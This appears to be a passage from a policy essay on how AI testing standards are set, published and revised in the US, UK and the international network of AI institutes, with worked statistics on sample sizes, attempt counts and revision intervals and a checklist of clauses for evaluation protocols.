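American policy on AI testing at the end of 2026 consists mostly of draft guidance and voluntary agreements. Official documents now often call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump prefers the term.

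On 24 November 2026, CAISSI issued an initial draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for public comment for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. That is longer than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it is reasonable for a document on uplift studies, because most of the difficulties in designing one have little to do with the particular model.

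A standard can require researchers to justify their sample size without naming any model or task. Suppose 10% of amateurs can complete a harmless laboratory task without AI, and researchers want to detect an increase to 20% with AI. They need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, they would probably miss it, and a company might wrongly report that its model made no difference.

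NIST's drafts also show how to make revisions visible. In November, NIST (2026) released a separate draft on attacks against AI systems, numbered SP 2400-102e2026. The number includes the edition year, so a full citation identifies the edition. The draft's comment period is only 39 days.

The government's own tests are much less open. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework to test the hacking abilities of frontier models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished it by their deadline. But on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it.

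The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, security officials develop a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since many already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

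The government has good reason to classify the tasks, which could help attackers or leak into training data, but that reason does not apply to the rules for valid evidence. It could publish how many attempts a model gets, how testers estimate the margin of error and who reviews a disputed result without revealing any tasks. Developers and foreign testers could then at least check the method.

Six companies went a little further in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four kinds of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board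 committee.

According to Mascellino, the signatories will also meet regularly to develop shared safety standards. The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

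The companies know the most about testing their models, so they should help write the standards, but not alone, since each has an interest in tests it can pass. The accord's promise of outside audits also depends on a shared standard. Until one exists, an auditor can only check a company against the company's own rules or criteria the auditor chooses, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about identical controls.

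### The UK institute and the international network

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. If testers publish their Inspect code and settings, others can repeat the test or find out why their results differ.

Those settings can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report 40%, while a tester who allows three and counts any success will report 78%. Neither has made a mistake, but anyone comparing the two results would think they came from very different models.

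The institute also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, which began in 2024 and includes bodies from the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Members have run joint tests, mainly to improve their methods rather than to rank models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, they studied how choices such as the number of attempts and the token limit affected the results.

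The network cannot make binding rules, but that may be useful at this stage. Its members can try a method on several models, discard it if it fails, and take the methods that work to ISO or CEN-CENELEC. Formal committees would then spend their three years on requirements that somebody had already tested. This depends on whether the institutes publish enough detail for others to repeat their work, and whether governments keep funding them.

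### What frequent revision costs

Every revision creates work. Testers have to link the old and new versions so that people can still follow progress over time. Companies have to read the changes, repeat their tests and update their records. A simple formula shows how to balance this work against the drawbacks of using an outdated test.

Let *K* be the total cost of one revision and *T* the number of years between revisions. Suppose the harm from an outdated test starts at zero after each revision and grows steadily, so that after a year it is costing *s* per year. The average annual cost is then *K*/*T* + *sT*/2, which is lowest when:

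*T* = √(2*K*/*s*)

In an example with invented figures, a revision costs €1 million and *s* is €2 million, so the best interval between revisions is one year. If AI progress becomes seven times faster, *s* rises to €14 million and the best interval falls to about four and a half months. The interval shrinks less than sevenfold because each revision still costs €1 million.

Making revisions cheaper helps in both cases. If only the protocol has to change, a revision might cost €40,000 instead of €1 million. At the original rate of progress, the best interval would then be about two and a half months, and the average annual cost would fall from €2 million to €400,000. The formula assumes that harm grows steadily, so it understates the harm if an outdated test could miss a catastrophic danger. A standard therefore needs both a schedule for review and events that trigger an early one.

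Revising standards costs small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. If each revision costs a company €20,000 and there are two a year, a company with annual revenue of €2 million spends 2% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of €2 billion spends 0.002%. Regulators can reduce the burden on small companies by applying the fastest-changing protocols only to frontier developers and giving small companies an extra year to adopt the rest.

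Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to weaken a standard. A large company can send staff to every meeting, while a charity or a university department may manage one a year. But when a standard changes only every five years, companies have a strong reason to focus their lobbying on that one revision, and the result stays in force until the next. Frequent changes are safer if each one is small and the standard's owner publishes who proposed it. Larger changes, especially any that would allow a model the old version would have stopped, should go back to the slower committee.

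### A checklist for drafters

A standard or protocol meant to change should contain at least six clauses. The wording in the table is for an invented protocol that tests hacking ability.

| Clause | Example wording | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | "This is version 4.2. Every published result must name the version." | People compare scores from different tests. |
| Owner | "The national testing institute owns this protocol. Nobody employed by a developer may approve changes." | Everyone assumes that somebody else is keeping it up to date. |
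| Review date | "The owner reviews the protocol every six months and publishes its decision, even if nothing changes." | An outdated test stays in use because nobody reopens it. |
| Early-review events | "A review begins within seven days if tasks leak, if the test can no longer separate the best models, or if a model it cleared causes a serious incident." | Testers wait months to fix a problem they already know about. |
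| Overlap period | "For three months, testers run the old and new versions on the same models." | Nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the test. |
| Retirement rule | "After the overlap, testers may use the old version only to clear weaker models. If its tasks have leaked, they stop using it at once." | Developers keep quoting the version that flatters them. |

The overlap clause needs particular care because developers may want to choose which version counts. Suppose a dangerous model has an independent 30% chance of passing each version. It would get through 51% of the time if the developer could rely on the more favorable result, but only 9% of the time if it had to pass both. During the overlap, the more worrying result should therefore decide whether the developer adds safeguards.
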